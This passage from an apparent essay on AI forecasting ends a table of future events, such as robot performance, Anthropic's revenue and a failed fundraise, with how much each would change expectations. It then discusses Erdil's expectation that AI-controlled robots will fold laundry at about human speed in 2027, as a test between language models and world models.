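| Robots controlled by language models can't do simple household jobs that world models have mastered | A great deal for physical work, little for office work |
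| Anthropic's revenue falls while the price of a given score keeps dropping | Some, because it would suggest that customers want something the tests don't measure |
| A large AI company fails to raise money | Little |

The robotics result may come soonest. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If language models do this first, one of the main arguments for world models will be much weaker. If a world model does it while language models still perform poorly, world models will have succeeded in the field their supporters chose, much as neural networks succeeded in image recognition before they spread to translation.
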